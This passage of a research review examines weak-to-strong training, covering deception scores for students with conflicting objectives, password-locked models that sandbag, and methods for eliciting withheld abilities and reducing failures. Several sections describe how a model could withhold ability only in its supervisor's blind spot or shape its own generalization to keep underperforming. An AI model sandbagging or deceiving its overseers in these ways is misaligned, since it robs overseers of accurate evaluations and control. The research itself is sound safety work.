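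The broader measure supports this. By that measure, the student whose supervisor was trained by reinforcement learning did worse on HH-RLHF too, at 0.300 against 0.238. Only about a quarter of the errors counted in the 0.300 fell where the supervisor was near 50-50, compared with about two-thirds of those in the 0.238. A student's blind-spot score therefore seems to depend on both how often the student is confident and how far its confident errors coincide with its supervisor's. The covariance predicts the score less well, probably because it combines the two. It grows when either model becomes more confident, which tends to raise the score, but also when the models become more alike, which tends to lower it.

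A developer who chose between these pipelines on HH-RLHF by blind-spot score alone would pick the one whose student and supervisor share a larger number of confident mistakes, which are no easier to catch.

### What a conflicting objective adds

Yang and colleagues also calculated the absolute score for students with an implicit conflict, again using the ceiling model as the reference. The score was higher than for students without a conflict, and they conclude that conflicting objectives make the problem worse.

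If the absolute score is higher with a conflict than without one, the conflict's errors are more concentrated in the region only the strong model knows than the errors caused by the labels, unless the conflict also corrected answers elsewhere. Suppose a student without a conflict gets 200 cases wrong that the ceiling model gets right, and 60 of these are in that region, so the score is 0.30. The conflict then adds 100 errors and corrects none. If 30 of the new errors are in the region, the score stays at 0.30 (90 / 300). If 45 are, it rises to 0.35 (105 / 300).

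This comparison is better evidence that the conflict adds an effect than a positive deception score alone, because it accounts for the ordinary failures of weak supervision. It still has the weaknesses of the underlying experiments, including single runs and unequal amounts of training data. Yang and colleagues report the scores as plots of shares, so the number of extra errors is unclear. In the invented example, the conflict raises the score by only 0.05 but increases errors in the region from 60 to 105.

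Osooli and colleagues found that the blind-spot score varied from 0.002 to 0.457 depending on the dataset and the training methods, even with no second objective. A researcher who compares a student that has a conflicting objective with one trained by another method could therefore mistake a difference in confidence for an effect of the conflict. The two students need the same supervisor, data and training algorithm. Reporting their accuracy and the spread of their confidence along with the score would also help.

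The evidence suggests that conflicting objectives add to failures that weak labels already cause. Even if a developer removed every conflicting objective from training, the student would probably still make mistakes that its supervisor cannot see.

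## Can weak supervision recover abilities that a student was trained to withhold?

Earlier training can teach a student to perform below its ability, and this behaviour then conflicts with the aim of weak-to-strong training. Correct demonstrations usually undo it, and often very few are needed. Demonstrations from a weaker model, which more closely match weak supervision, usually leave the student well below its ability.

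### How researchers build a student that withholds

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built students whose hidden ability they could measure directly. They began with a capable pretrained model and two sources of answers. The strong source, $\pi^{\text{strong}}$, was usually the same model after extra training on the task. The weak source, $\pi^{\text{weak}}$, was a much smaller model that had learned to imitate the strong one, so that it at least attempted each problem. They then fine-tuned the capable model on a mixture of the two:

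$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \,\cup\, \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\; y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an answer and pwd is the password, which by default was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The two halves are the same size. In the weak half, 80% of the prompts contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn to recognize the correct password rather than react to any odd addition.

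| Task | Problems | Student | Weaker model it imitates | Source of correct demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Explaining what is wrong with faulty code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | reference critiques |
| Multiple choice (MMLU, an exam-style benchmark) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | true labels |

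To test a method of recovering the ability, the researchers applied the method and then tested the student, both without the password. The student's score with the password shows what it was withholding and serves as the strong ceiling.

### How many correct demonstrations it takes

On the tasks with long written answers, a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. On multiple-choice tasks, recovering most of the hidden performance took a few hundred demonstrations.

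Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer is less informative than a full solution and easier to memorize. A choice among four options carries at most two bits of information. The labels in most weak-to-strong experiments are more like multiple-choice answers than full solutions. When Yang and colleagues' students saw only which of two responses the supervisor preferred, for example, each label carried at most one bit. The single-demonstration results therefore probably overstate how quickly such labels would stop a student from withholding its abilities.

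Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, where they fine-tuned two password-locked Mistral models on a small number of correct multiple-choice answers. Full fine-tuning brought the models to only 28% and 18% accuracy, and LoRA to 39% and 21%, with large differences between runs. Putting five examples in the prompt gave 58% and 51%, so the models still had the ability and fine-tuning had failed to bring it out.

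The student must also be able to imitate the correct demonstrations. On the critique task, students trained on the reference critiques never reached their performance with the password, no matter how many critiques they saw. They reached it when trained on critiques from $\pi^{\text{strong}}$, which were presumably closer to what they would have written themselves.

The single-demonstration result has been replicated on a much larger model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between two teams of researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on some tasks, and the other team tried to identify those two. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on one successful transcript from a stronger Claude model recovered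 the full withheld performance in both.

One of the two models, Oak, withheld ability only on a set of cybersecurity challenges. The password raised its score there by 13 percentage points, while one demonstration raised it by about 35. Some of that larger gain can't have come from recovering withheld ability, so the score with the password is not a strict upper limit. Honest models also improved, in some cases by 10 points, so a jump in performance is poor evidence that a model was withholding anything.

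### When the demonstrations come from a weaker model

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked students on demonstrations from Llama 7B, an older model that performs worse than the students do with their passwords. This is the part of their work closest to weak-to-strong training. The students outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their performance with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap.

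As with any weak labels, a student that fits these demonstrations also copies the demonstrator's mistakes, so more data would only make the imitation more accurate. Greenblatt and colleagues think their students outperformed Llama 7B, as cooperative students outperform their supervisors, because the weaker model's errors were too hard to copy fully.

The student may therefore fall short because it is still withholding, or because it has stopped withholding and learned Llama 7B's mistakes instead. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train an unlocked copy of the same model on the same demonstrations. As an invented example, suppose Llama 7B solves 20% of a set of problems, and the locked student reaches 35% after training on its demonstrations and 60% when given the password. If the unlocked copy also reaches 35%, the lock is gone and the bad demonstrations explain the whole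 shortfall. If the unlocked copy reaches 50%, the earlier training to withhold still accounts for 15 points of the shortfall.

The main results compare the student with Llama 7B and with its own performance under the password, so they don't settle this. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the shortfall, since cooperative students rarely recover the whole gap either.

In the first of two smaller experiments on how withholding students react to weak demonstrations, the researchers gave some students a second password that made them imitate a model of intermediate strength. When fine-tuned on that model's answers, these students matched its correctness faster and more closely than ordinary locked students did. A student that can already imitate its supervisor can easily fit the weak labels without using its own ability. This is discouraging because a very capable model might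 well be able to predict its supervisor's answers.

In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned locked students on answers from $\pi^{\text{weak}}$, the model the students were already imitating. These answers showed no ability that the locked students weren't already showing, yet performance rose slightly on two of the four tasks, a gain the researchers call spurious. It was too small to explain their main results, but it suggests that almost any further training can slightly weaken this kind of lock. Some of the gain under Llama 7B could have the same cause.

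Demonstrations from a weaker model work much better when someone filters out the mistakes. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to withhold its coding ability when the prompt contained a trigger. It passed about 20% of test cases with the trigger and about 65% without it. They then fine-tuned it on only the high-scoring solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Within about 100 training steps, the larger model did as well with the trigger as without it.

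The comparison with the Llama 7B experiment is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that the demonstrator's errors are a bigger obstacle than its limited ability. To filter out errors, someone has to recognize them. Tests make this feasible for code, but a weak supervisor can't recognize errors in its blind spot. The larger model also reasoned openly about underperforming, and Jang and colleagues expect such behaviour to be relatively easy to remove.

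In safety evaluations, Anthropic tried to bring out dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that if a model can do much more than its demonstrator, a low score after such training is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

### When the supervisor can demonstrate only some of the tasks

A supervisor with limited knowledge might still give correct demonstrations on the problems it understands. Whether these help on other problems seems to depend on where the student withholds its abilities.

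Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked students on 512 correct demonstrations from a single domain and tested them on the others. They divided mathematics problems by topic and also by difficulty, and demonstrations from one group fully unlocked the rest. On multiple-choice questions, the benefit varied by subject. Giving each domain its own password mostly didn't prevent this spread, though they had expected it might. However, the separate locks were of lower quality, especially where the domains were hard to tell apart, such as difficulty levels. On this evidence, someone who could solve only the easier mathematics problems might be able to unlock a student's ability on harder ones.

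The two withholding models in the auditing game gave more mixed results. Cedar withheld on many tasks, and a single demonstration on graduate-level science questions raised its score by 17 points on the cybersecurity challenges and by 41 points at tic-tac-toe. Oak, which withheld only on the cybersecurity challenges, showed almost no transfer. One demonstration from a set of reasoning tasks raised its score on those tasks by 7 points but did not improve its score on the cybersecurity challenges.

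The choice of demonstration tasks can explain the difference. Greenblatt and colleagues' demonstrations, like Cedar's, came mostly from tasks on which the student was withholding, so the student had to change that behaviour to fit them. Oak was already doing its best on the reasoning tasks, so it could fit its demonstrations while still withholding on the challenges.

Oak is the more worrying case for weak supervision, although it is only one model. Suppose a student performs honestly wherever its supervisor is competent and withholds only in the supervisor's blind spot. Every correct demonstration the supervisor can give would be on a problem the student already answers properly, so training on those demonstrations would not push it to stop withholding.

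### Rewarding correct answers

Checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing one, so Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations. The student got a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each incorrect one.

One method was expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the student answered 640 problems once each, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, breaking ties at random. Another method, iterated DPO, had the student answer each problem twice and then trained it to prefer the correct answer when only one of the two was correct. Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques. They did worse on mathematics, where the locked student was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solves the problems.

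Some arithmetic shows why the starting point matters so much. This table gives the expected result of one round of expert iteration for students that start at different levels:

| Share of answers correct at the start | Correct answers among 640 | Correct share of the 64 used for training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 | about 100% |
| 1% | 6.4 | about 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.064 | about 0.1% |

A student that starts at 10% accuracy trains almost entirely on correct answers from the first round. At 1%, the training set is still ten times as accurate as the student, so the student can improve gradually. At 0.01%, a correct answer turns up about once every 16 rounds, alongside 63 wrong ones. These methods failed altogether on a student locked to produce random tokens, as one would expect.

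Weak demonstrations can help even though they aren't enough on their own. Students that first trained briefly on answers from a Pythia model with 7 billion parameters often reached high performance in fewer steps of reinforcement learning. The demonstrations only had to raise the success rate enough for the student to learn from the rewards. This first stage worked best when it ended earlier than one would choose from the student's measured performance.

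All of these rewards came from a reliable check of correctness, which a weak supervisor couldn't provide in its blind spot. In a variation closer to that situation, the researchers replaced the check on the coding task with GPT-3.5's rating of each answer. The student learned faster at first, but its performance eventually got worse because the answers GPT-3.5 rated most highly were not always correct.

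Reinforcement learning also relies on the student sometimes producing good answers, and Jang and colleagues have shown that researchers can build models that resist this training.

### Reading the answer from the student's activations

If training doesn't make a student give the right answer, it may still be possible to find that answer in its activations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues created 12 datasets to test this on models they had fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" was in the prompt.

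They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The hardest test resembles weak supervision. The probe trains only on easy questions in contexts where the model answers truthfully, and then has to judge hard questions in contexts where the model answers untruthfully.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts on questions harder than its training ones, and 89% on questions that were no harder. Probes worked particularly well in the middle layers, where the activations tended to reflect what the model knew regardless of what it said.

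These figures are impressive for a method that never trains on a hard question, but they aren't directly comparable with the PGRs of trained students. AUROC measures ranking, not accuracy, and the probe doesn't make the student any more truthful. The labels on the easy questions were also correct, so this tests a supervisor that is reliable on easy questions, not one that makes mistakes on those too.

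The probe could also have learned something other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested probes and prompting methods on data where another feature was more prominent than truth. In one dataset, a Llama model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In another, statements varied in both accuracy and political leaning, and most methods picked up the leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. No method worked reliably, including a probe trained on correctly labelled easy statements, and combining methods helped only partly. Mallen and colleagues' probes may have benefited from models in which truth was an unusually prominent feature.

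Other researchers change the activations and let the model answer for itself. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compare a model's activations when it performs honestly with its activations when it withholds. The average difference gives a direction $v$, scaled to length 1. They then replace each activation $h$ with

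$$h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^\star v$$

This replaces the activation's component along $v$ with $t^\star$, the average value under honest performance. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the edit recovered 94% to 101% of the withheld performance on multiple-choice questions. That matched fine-tuning, and two to five pairs of examples were enough to find $v$.

In one closely examined model, performance stayed low until the edit had moved the activations about 60% of the way to their honest value, and then rose sharply. This threshold helps explain why earlier attempts to nudge activations in the right direction had failed.

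The method needs no correct labels, but it needs activations from a context in which the model performs honestly. For the password-locked models, Le and colleagues got these by supplying the password. A supervisor facing an unfamiliar student wouldn't have the password, and might not be able to tell an honest answer from a withheld one in the blind spot. The direction also depended on how the model had come to withhold, since a direction found in a model prompted to withhold did not work on one fine-tuned to do so.

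Adding random noise to a model's weights requires even less information. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) found in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that noise can improve the performance of a model that is withholding an ability, probably because it disrupts the withholding before it damages the ability. In one setting, it recovered the full performance of a 120-billion-parameter Mistral model. But it has done badly on password-locked models, failing on all eleven of Le and colleagues' models and recovering little in Niyigaba and colleagues' experiments. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried it on their own models and found that it sometimes improved honest performance too.

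A model can also withhold a single fact instead of a skill. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internals, and they describe the work as a proof of concept.

### A password is not a goal

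Researchers train password-locked models to withhold abilities unless a password is present. Greenblatt and colleagues list several ways this could make them easier to unlock than a model that withholds abilities because of its own objectives. The password condition may be simpler than whatever would control such a model's behaviour. The correct answers may also be easier to elicit, because the locked model was trained to give them whenever the password was present. And since $\pi^{\text{weak}}$ had learned to imitate good answers, even the locked behaviour gave reinforcement learning a useful starting point.

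They also tested whether fine-tuning might add only superficial behaviour that further fine-tuning easily removes. They trained small transformers (18 million parameters) to apply sequences of simple functions to four numbers. Some learned the task first and the lock afterwards, as in the main experiments, while others learned both together from scratch. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent, though the total was still small. The main results could be too optimistic for a large model whose withholding developed during pretraining, but whether by a similar factor or a much larger one can't be determined from a toy task.

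In a post on the Alignment Forum, two of the researchers, Roger and Greenblatt, discuss a deeper difference between password-locked models and scheming ones. Nothing in a password-locked model opposes being unlocked, and when fine-tuning on one topic restores performance on another, it does so because of how neural networks tend to generalize. A model that understood its situation might influence how it generalizes, for instance by doing well on exactly the tasks in the demonstrations and continuing to withhold on everything else. Roger and Greenblatt regard their results as moderate evidence that scheming models would struggle to withhold ability on tasks like these if developers took countermeasures, but they think the reinforcement-learning results could be considerably too optimistic about such models.

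Roger and Greenblatt also point out that weak-to-strong research has the opposite gap, since Burns and colleagues used weak labels but cooperative students. The password experiments used students that withhold abilities, but mostly trained them with correct demonstrations or reliable rewards. Among other projects, Roger and Greenblatt propose building locked models that can withstand the methods used in weak-to-strong training. A useful version would lock a student only on questions its supervisor can't answer, train it on that supervisor's labels, and compare it with an unlocked copy trained on the same labels.

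## Which changes to the training reduce the failures?

Yang and colleagues tried three remedies on students with an implicit conflict. Only one, passing the supervision through a model of intermediate strength, lowered the deception score consistently, and it did not remove the problem. Other researchers report much larger gains, but with cooperative students. Several of their methods also rely on the student's own answers in the cases its supervisor can't check.

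### Keeping only the good labels

If bad labels cause the failures, removing them should help. Yang and colleagues kept a weak label only if the supervisor's confidence in the correct response was at least 0.75. This filter requires the true labels, so a developer with a real weak supervisor couldn't use it. Yang and colleagues trained the students with SimPO and cut the number of helpfulness examples to match the remaining labels, so that the helpfulness objective would not outweigh the other one. They left out the explicit conflict because a student would rarely get such easy examples wrong, so its penalty would rarely apply.

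The deception scores did not fall reliably. Yang and colleagues suggest that a student might work out what its supervisor knows from the topics that remain after filtering. The filter and the deception score use the same cut-off for what the supervisor knows, so the student gets no training examples from the supervisor's blind spot.

Filtering helps some cooperative students, up to a point. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-Strong Generalization?*, the supervisor answered each mathematics question ten times, and the researchers kept the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. On grade-school problems, this raised the PGR of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 student from 7% to 99%, but the whole gap was under 6 percentage points, so accuracy rose only from 75.2% to 80.3%. Stricter filters made the labels more accurate, but the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell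 from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and eventually the student got worse. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping when around 70% to 80% were.

A better filter might keep some correct labels in the blind spot. *Trust Functions* trains a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether the supervisor's answer is right. The network learns on one benchmark with known answers, then scores labels on others. On multiple-choice questions, 98% of the labels it kept were correct. A 13-billion-parameter student with a 1-billion-parameter supervisor improved from 73.8% to 80.9%, compared with 81.2% when trained on true labels and 74.7% when trained on randomly chosen weak labels. The network did worse when the task format changed,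 for instance from multiple choice to chess.

This filter doesn't use the student, so a second objective in the student can't corrupt it. It can also keep a correct label that the supervisor gave with a confidence of only 0.6, which Yang and colleagues' filter would discard. That makes it a good candidate for a test with a conflicting objective, but the published tests, which cover general knowledge, mathematics and chess, did not include one.

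### Weighting labels by the supervisor's confidence

Yang and colleagues also tried keeping all the labels and giving the doubtful ones less influence. They multiplied the loss on each weakly labelled example by

$$|2w(x) - 1|$$

where $w$ is the supervisor's confidence in the correct response. A label of 0.5 gets a weight of 0, a label of 0.75 gets 0.5, and a label of 0.95 gets 0.9. The formula is symmetrical, so a label of 0.05 also gets 0.9, and a developer can calculate the weight without knowing which response is correct. Yang and colleagues tested this on reward models, since students in preference optimization never see the probabilities. The effect on the deception score was limited.

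This may be because the weighting removes almost all the harm from vague labels but leaves most of the harm from confidently wrong ones. In the reward-model experiments, a weak label $w$ changes the gap between the student's two scores in proportion to $w - M$, where $M$ is the student's own confidence. If the student is right with a confidence of 0.9, a vague label of 0.55 gives a value of −0.35 without weighting and −0.035 with it. A confidently wrong label of 0.1 gives −0.80 without weighting and −0.64 with it.

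A second possible reason is that Yang and colleagues appear to have left the helpfulness loss at full strength. Where the supervisor is unsure, the harmlessness signal then shrinks but the conflicting helpfulness signal doesn't, so the method could strengthen the conflict in the blind spot. Scaling both losses to the same total would make the test fairer.

### Passing supervision through an intermediate model

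In bootstrapping, the weak supervisor trains a slightly stronger model, which then labels data for an even stronger one. Burns and colleagues tried this on cooperative students with two intermediate models. It worked well on chess puzzles, where accuracy kept rising as students got larger instead of levelling off as it did under direct supervision. In preliminary experiments on language tasks, the gains were small, and on reward modelling there were none.

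Burns and colleagues attribute the difference to how PGR changes with the size of the gap. On chess, students recovered a smaller share of a large gap than of a small one, so several small steps worked better than one large step. On the other tasks, a larger gap did not reduce the share recovered.

This explanation seems incomplete, because small steps should help even if PGR is the same for every gap. Suppose four models would reach accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% with true labels, and every student recovers half of the gap. The strongest model then reaches 75% under direct supervision and about 81% through the chain. With a PGR of 0.1, as in reward modelling, the figures are 63% and about 66%. Burns and colleagues found no gain in reward modelling, so the later steps probably recovered less than the first, perhaps because errors carried over from each model to the next. The results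 in *Trust Functions* fit this account, since the gains built up along the chain when a filter was used at every step.

Yang and colleagues used Mistral-7B as the final student and tried every available model between it and each supervisor. The intermediate model trained on the supervisor's labels, then labelled the data for Mistral. Compared with direct supervision, Mistral's accuracy rose, and its deception score was lower in every case. They calculated the score from the original supervisor's confidence, so the drop isn't just the result of switching to a supervisor with a smaller blind spot.

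The gain in accuracy is a little surprising, because the task resembles reward modelling, where Burns and colleagues saw no benefit from an intermediate model. But under SimPO, students of the smallest supervisors did worse than the supervisors themselves. Large gaps between supervisor and student harmed performance, as they did on chess, so an intermediate model had more room to help.

The test was also favourable because the conflicting objective entered only at the final stage, so the intermediate model was a cooperative student. A developer who wants helpful models would probably train the intermediate one for helpfulness too. That model might then lose correct answers in the original supervisor's blind spot, and its errors would become training labels for the final student. Adding the helpfulness examples at both stages would show how much of the improvement survives.

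### Reinforcing the student's confidence

The largest gain in the original experiments came from the auxiliary confidence loss, which encourages a student to trust its own verdict when it disagrees with its supervisor. Let $f$ be the student's probability for an answer, $w$ the supervisor's, and $h$ the student's probability rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

$$L = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\,w(x) + \alpha\,h(x)\big)$$

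The student's target is a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$, the weight on the student's prediction, from 0 to its maximum over the first fifth of training, so that the weak labels dominated at the start. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. They set the rounding cut-off so that half of the predictions in each batch rounded to 1, which matched their balanced datasets.

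Adding an auxiliary confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Students trained with the loss also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Smaller students, however, did slightly worse with the loss than without it.

Later tests of the confidence loss with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student gave less impressive results. The figures for the two smaller supervisors come from Lang and colleagues' work on selective training, and those for the largest come from *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025). Each cell gives PGR without the confidence loss, then with it.

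| Supervisor | SciQ (science questions) | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | CosmosQA (reading comprehension) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46% → 61% | 4% → −11% | 21% → 27% |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion parameters | 45% → 59% | 18% → 33% | 21% → 21% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 44% → 41% | 51% → 56% | 30% → 17% |

The loss did worst on BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, where the student trained without it had barely outperformed its supervisor. The loss reinforces the student's own predictions, which helps only if they are better than the supervisor's labels.

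None of these students had a conflicting objective, so we can only infer how the loss would affect one that did. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and $f$ is the student's confidence in the correct answer. If the conflict has pushed $f$ below 0.5, then $h = 0$ and the target is $(1-\alpha)w$. When $\alpha$ is at least 0.5, this target can't exceed 0.5, however confident the supervisor is. For example, if $\alpha = 0.75$ and the supervisor correctly gives a label of 0.9, the target is 0.225. A student at 0.4 would then move further from the correct answer, whereas ordinary training would have corrected it. The loss could therefore reinforce failures even on cases the supervisor labels correctly.

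The same loss could protect answers that the conflict hasn't yet overturned. In the electricity case, the student without a conflict had a confidence of 0.53 and the supervisor 0.43. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target would be about 0.86. If the student reached it, the shift that the conflict produced in that case would have left it at about 0.70, still correct. (The real student saw only choices, so the loss would need adapting.)

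The order of training probably matters a great deal. A developer who finished weak-to-strong training before adding the second objective might benefit from the confidence loss. A password-locked model already has the conflicting objective when weak-to-strong training begins, so the loss would reinforce the answers it gives while withholding its full ability. The loss would also make the student's confidence vary more widely, and Osooli and colleagues found that wider variation is associated with higher blind-spot scores.

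### Letting the student replace the weak labels

In selective weak-to-strong training, Lang and colleagues' classifier decides which weak labels to replace with the strong model's own answers. It learns from questions with known answers, and a label is replaced when the predicted chance that the strong model is right exceeds 0.8. The remaining weak labels are adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions:

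$$\text{new label} = 0.9 \times \text{weak label} + 0.1 \times \text{weighted average of the neighbours' labels}$$

Much of the improvement comes from the replacement. On CosmosQA with the 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, PGR was 45% with the full method and 21% without the classifier, the same as with ordinary weak labels.

The classifier has to work on questions whose answers nobody knows, and its results are mixed. When trained only on school science questions, it distinguished questions the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ, but 0.48 on grade-school mathematics, which is no better than guessing.

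A student with a conflicting objective might answer the classifier's training questions properly and fail only in its supervisor's blind spot. The classifier would then predict that the student is right, and a distorted answer would replace the weak label. The adjustment could spread the error to similar questions, although it can reverse only weak labels that are already close to 0.5. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that weak-to-strong deception could make the classifier unreliable, but they tested the classifier only on students without a conflicting objective.

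If the conflict comes from a second training signal, the developer could partly defend against it by collecting the strong model's answers before that signal enters training. This wouldn't help with a model that already withholds correct answers it could give.

The second stage of the method in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-Strong Generalization?* shows the same weakness more clearly. After training on the filtered labels, the student answers the questions that the filter discarded because its supervisor was unsure about them. The researchers keep the answers it gives consistently and train a fresh copy of the strong model on both sets. This raised PGR on the grade-school problems from 99% to 121%, meaning that the student did better than the ceiling model. Keeping all the student's answers usually gave worse results than skipping the second stage. Checking for consistency helps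 remove random mistakes, but it would not remove the answers of a student that always favours a second objective on some type of question. The researchers did not test such a student.

### Using debate to improve the supervisor

Debate uses the strong model to improve the weak labels before the student trains on them. Lang and colleagues have two copies of the strong model argue for opposite, randomly assigned answers over three turns. The weak supervisor takes the question and the transcript as input and trains on true labels. Four supervisors, each with different transcripts, then label the student's data, and their average prediction becomes the weak label.

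| Dataset | Supervisor's accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR, ordinary weak labels | PGR with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0% | 93.4% | 44.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 86.0% | 89.9% | 51.3% | 69.2% |
| CosmosQA | 87.5% | 89.8% | 30.4% | 56.5% |
| Anthropic HH (human preferences) | 48.8% | 50.8% | 35.0% | 70.0% |

The gaps are so narrow that these improvements amount to at most about one percentage point of accuracy. The last row, the closest to the conflict experiments, provides almost no evidence because even the ceiling model scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

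The supervisor also has to be good enough to follow the argument. Lang and colleagues avoided GPT-2 for this reason. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat their baselines on code and logic problems when the judge was above a capability threshold. Weak judges may still need debate more than strong ones do. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) weakened a judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. The judge's verdicts held up better during training when the opponent could reply, and better still when the first speaker could respond to that reply. With the normal judge, this third turn made no difference.

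Debate tolerates some dishonesty by design, since one debater always has to defend the wrong answer. It relies on the other debater to expose the false claims, which assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Lang and colleagues tested debate with ordinary pretrained models, but two copies of a student with a conflicting objective would share that objective, and the copy assigned the harmless response might argue for it badly. The supervisor could learn to discount such weak arguments, but only on questions like those for which it has true labels. Researchers could test for such arguments by first training the debaters on helpfulness examples, then measuring whether the side defending the harmless response loses more often in the supervisor's blind spot than elsewhere.

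## Which results from cooperative students carry over?

Cooperative students usually outperform their supervisors, and the main explanations all depend on what the student is like before training. The student may find its supervisor's errors hard to copy, or it may already know the intended task. A more mathematical account uses the student's disagreement with the supervisor to measure the errors it has rejected. A conflicting objective changes what the student is like, so none of these explanations transfers automatically. Findings about what a student knows will probably carry over better than findings about how it will answer.

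### Errors that are hard to copy

Larger students copy fewer of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when the fine-tuning data is limited. They would expect unlimited data to lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

To test how much the kind of error matters, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers on features extracted from a GPT-4-family model, using science questions. In one version, the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so the student could reproduce all its judgements and barely improved on it. In another, the researchers flipped true labels at random until they were only as accurate as that supervisor's, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random noise to the labels of an easily copied supervisor, the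 student filtered out the noise but kept the systematic errors, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor without the noise.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain when a student will correct errors that follow a pattern. They assume that each wrongly labelled example is similar to many correctly labelled ones. A student that treats similar examples alike can't copy the wrong labels without also getting the correctly labelled examples wrong, which raises its training loss. In their example, the supervisor labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy both rules exactly and learn nothing else. A classifier built on a pretrained language model's representation improves on the rules, and also does reasonably well on texts that contain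 neither word.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from a simplified model. The student gains only if some resource shared by the two training stages is limited enough to keep out the supervisor's error but not so limited that it blocks the correct signal.

These accounts assume that the student can't easily learn to reproduce the supervisor's errors. A conflicting objective could make this easier. Suppose a supervisor tends to mistake detailed, helpful-sounding responses for harmless ones. A cooperative student might find those errors hard to predict. A student that also trains on helpfulness already leans towards such responses, which matches many of the wrong labels, so it can learn the errors more easily from the same labels. Students trained to imitate a weaker model can reproduce the supervisor's errors even more directly,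 as the password experiments showed.

The neighbour argument has the same weakness. Common and obscure poisons are presumably neighbours, but the student that Yang and colleagues worry about treats them differently. But if the second objective is unrelated to the supervisor's errors, much of the protection should remain. Researchers could check this by comparing how often students with and without conflicting objectives repeat those errors, especially where the wrong label favours the more helpful response.

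### A task the student already knows

Burns and colleagues also tested the idea that weak labels mainly indicate which of the student's existing abilities to use. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of large models, using true labels. Averaged over several language tasks, the classifiers were 72% accurate on the original models, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. Fine-tuning the models on weak labels beforehand made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. The classifiers then reached 78%, which was noticeably better than the weakly trained students' own answers.

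Making a task more prominent beforehand also helped. In reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the responses, without labels showing which ones people preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model that had the same initial training.

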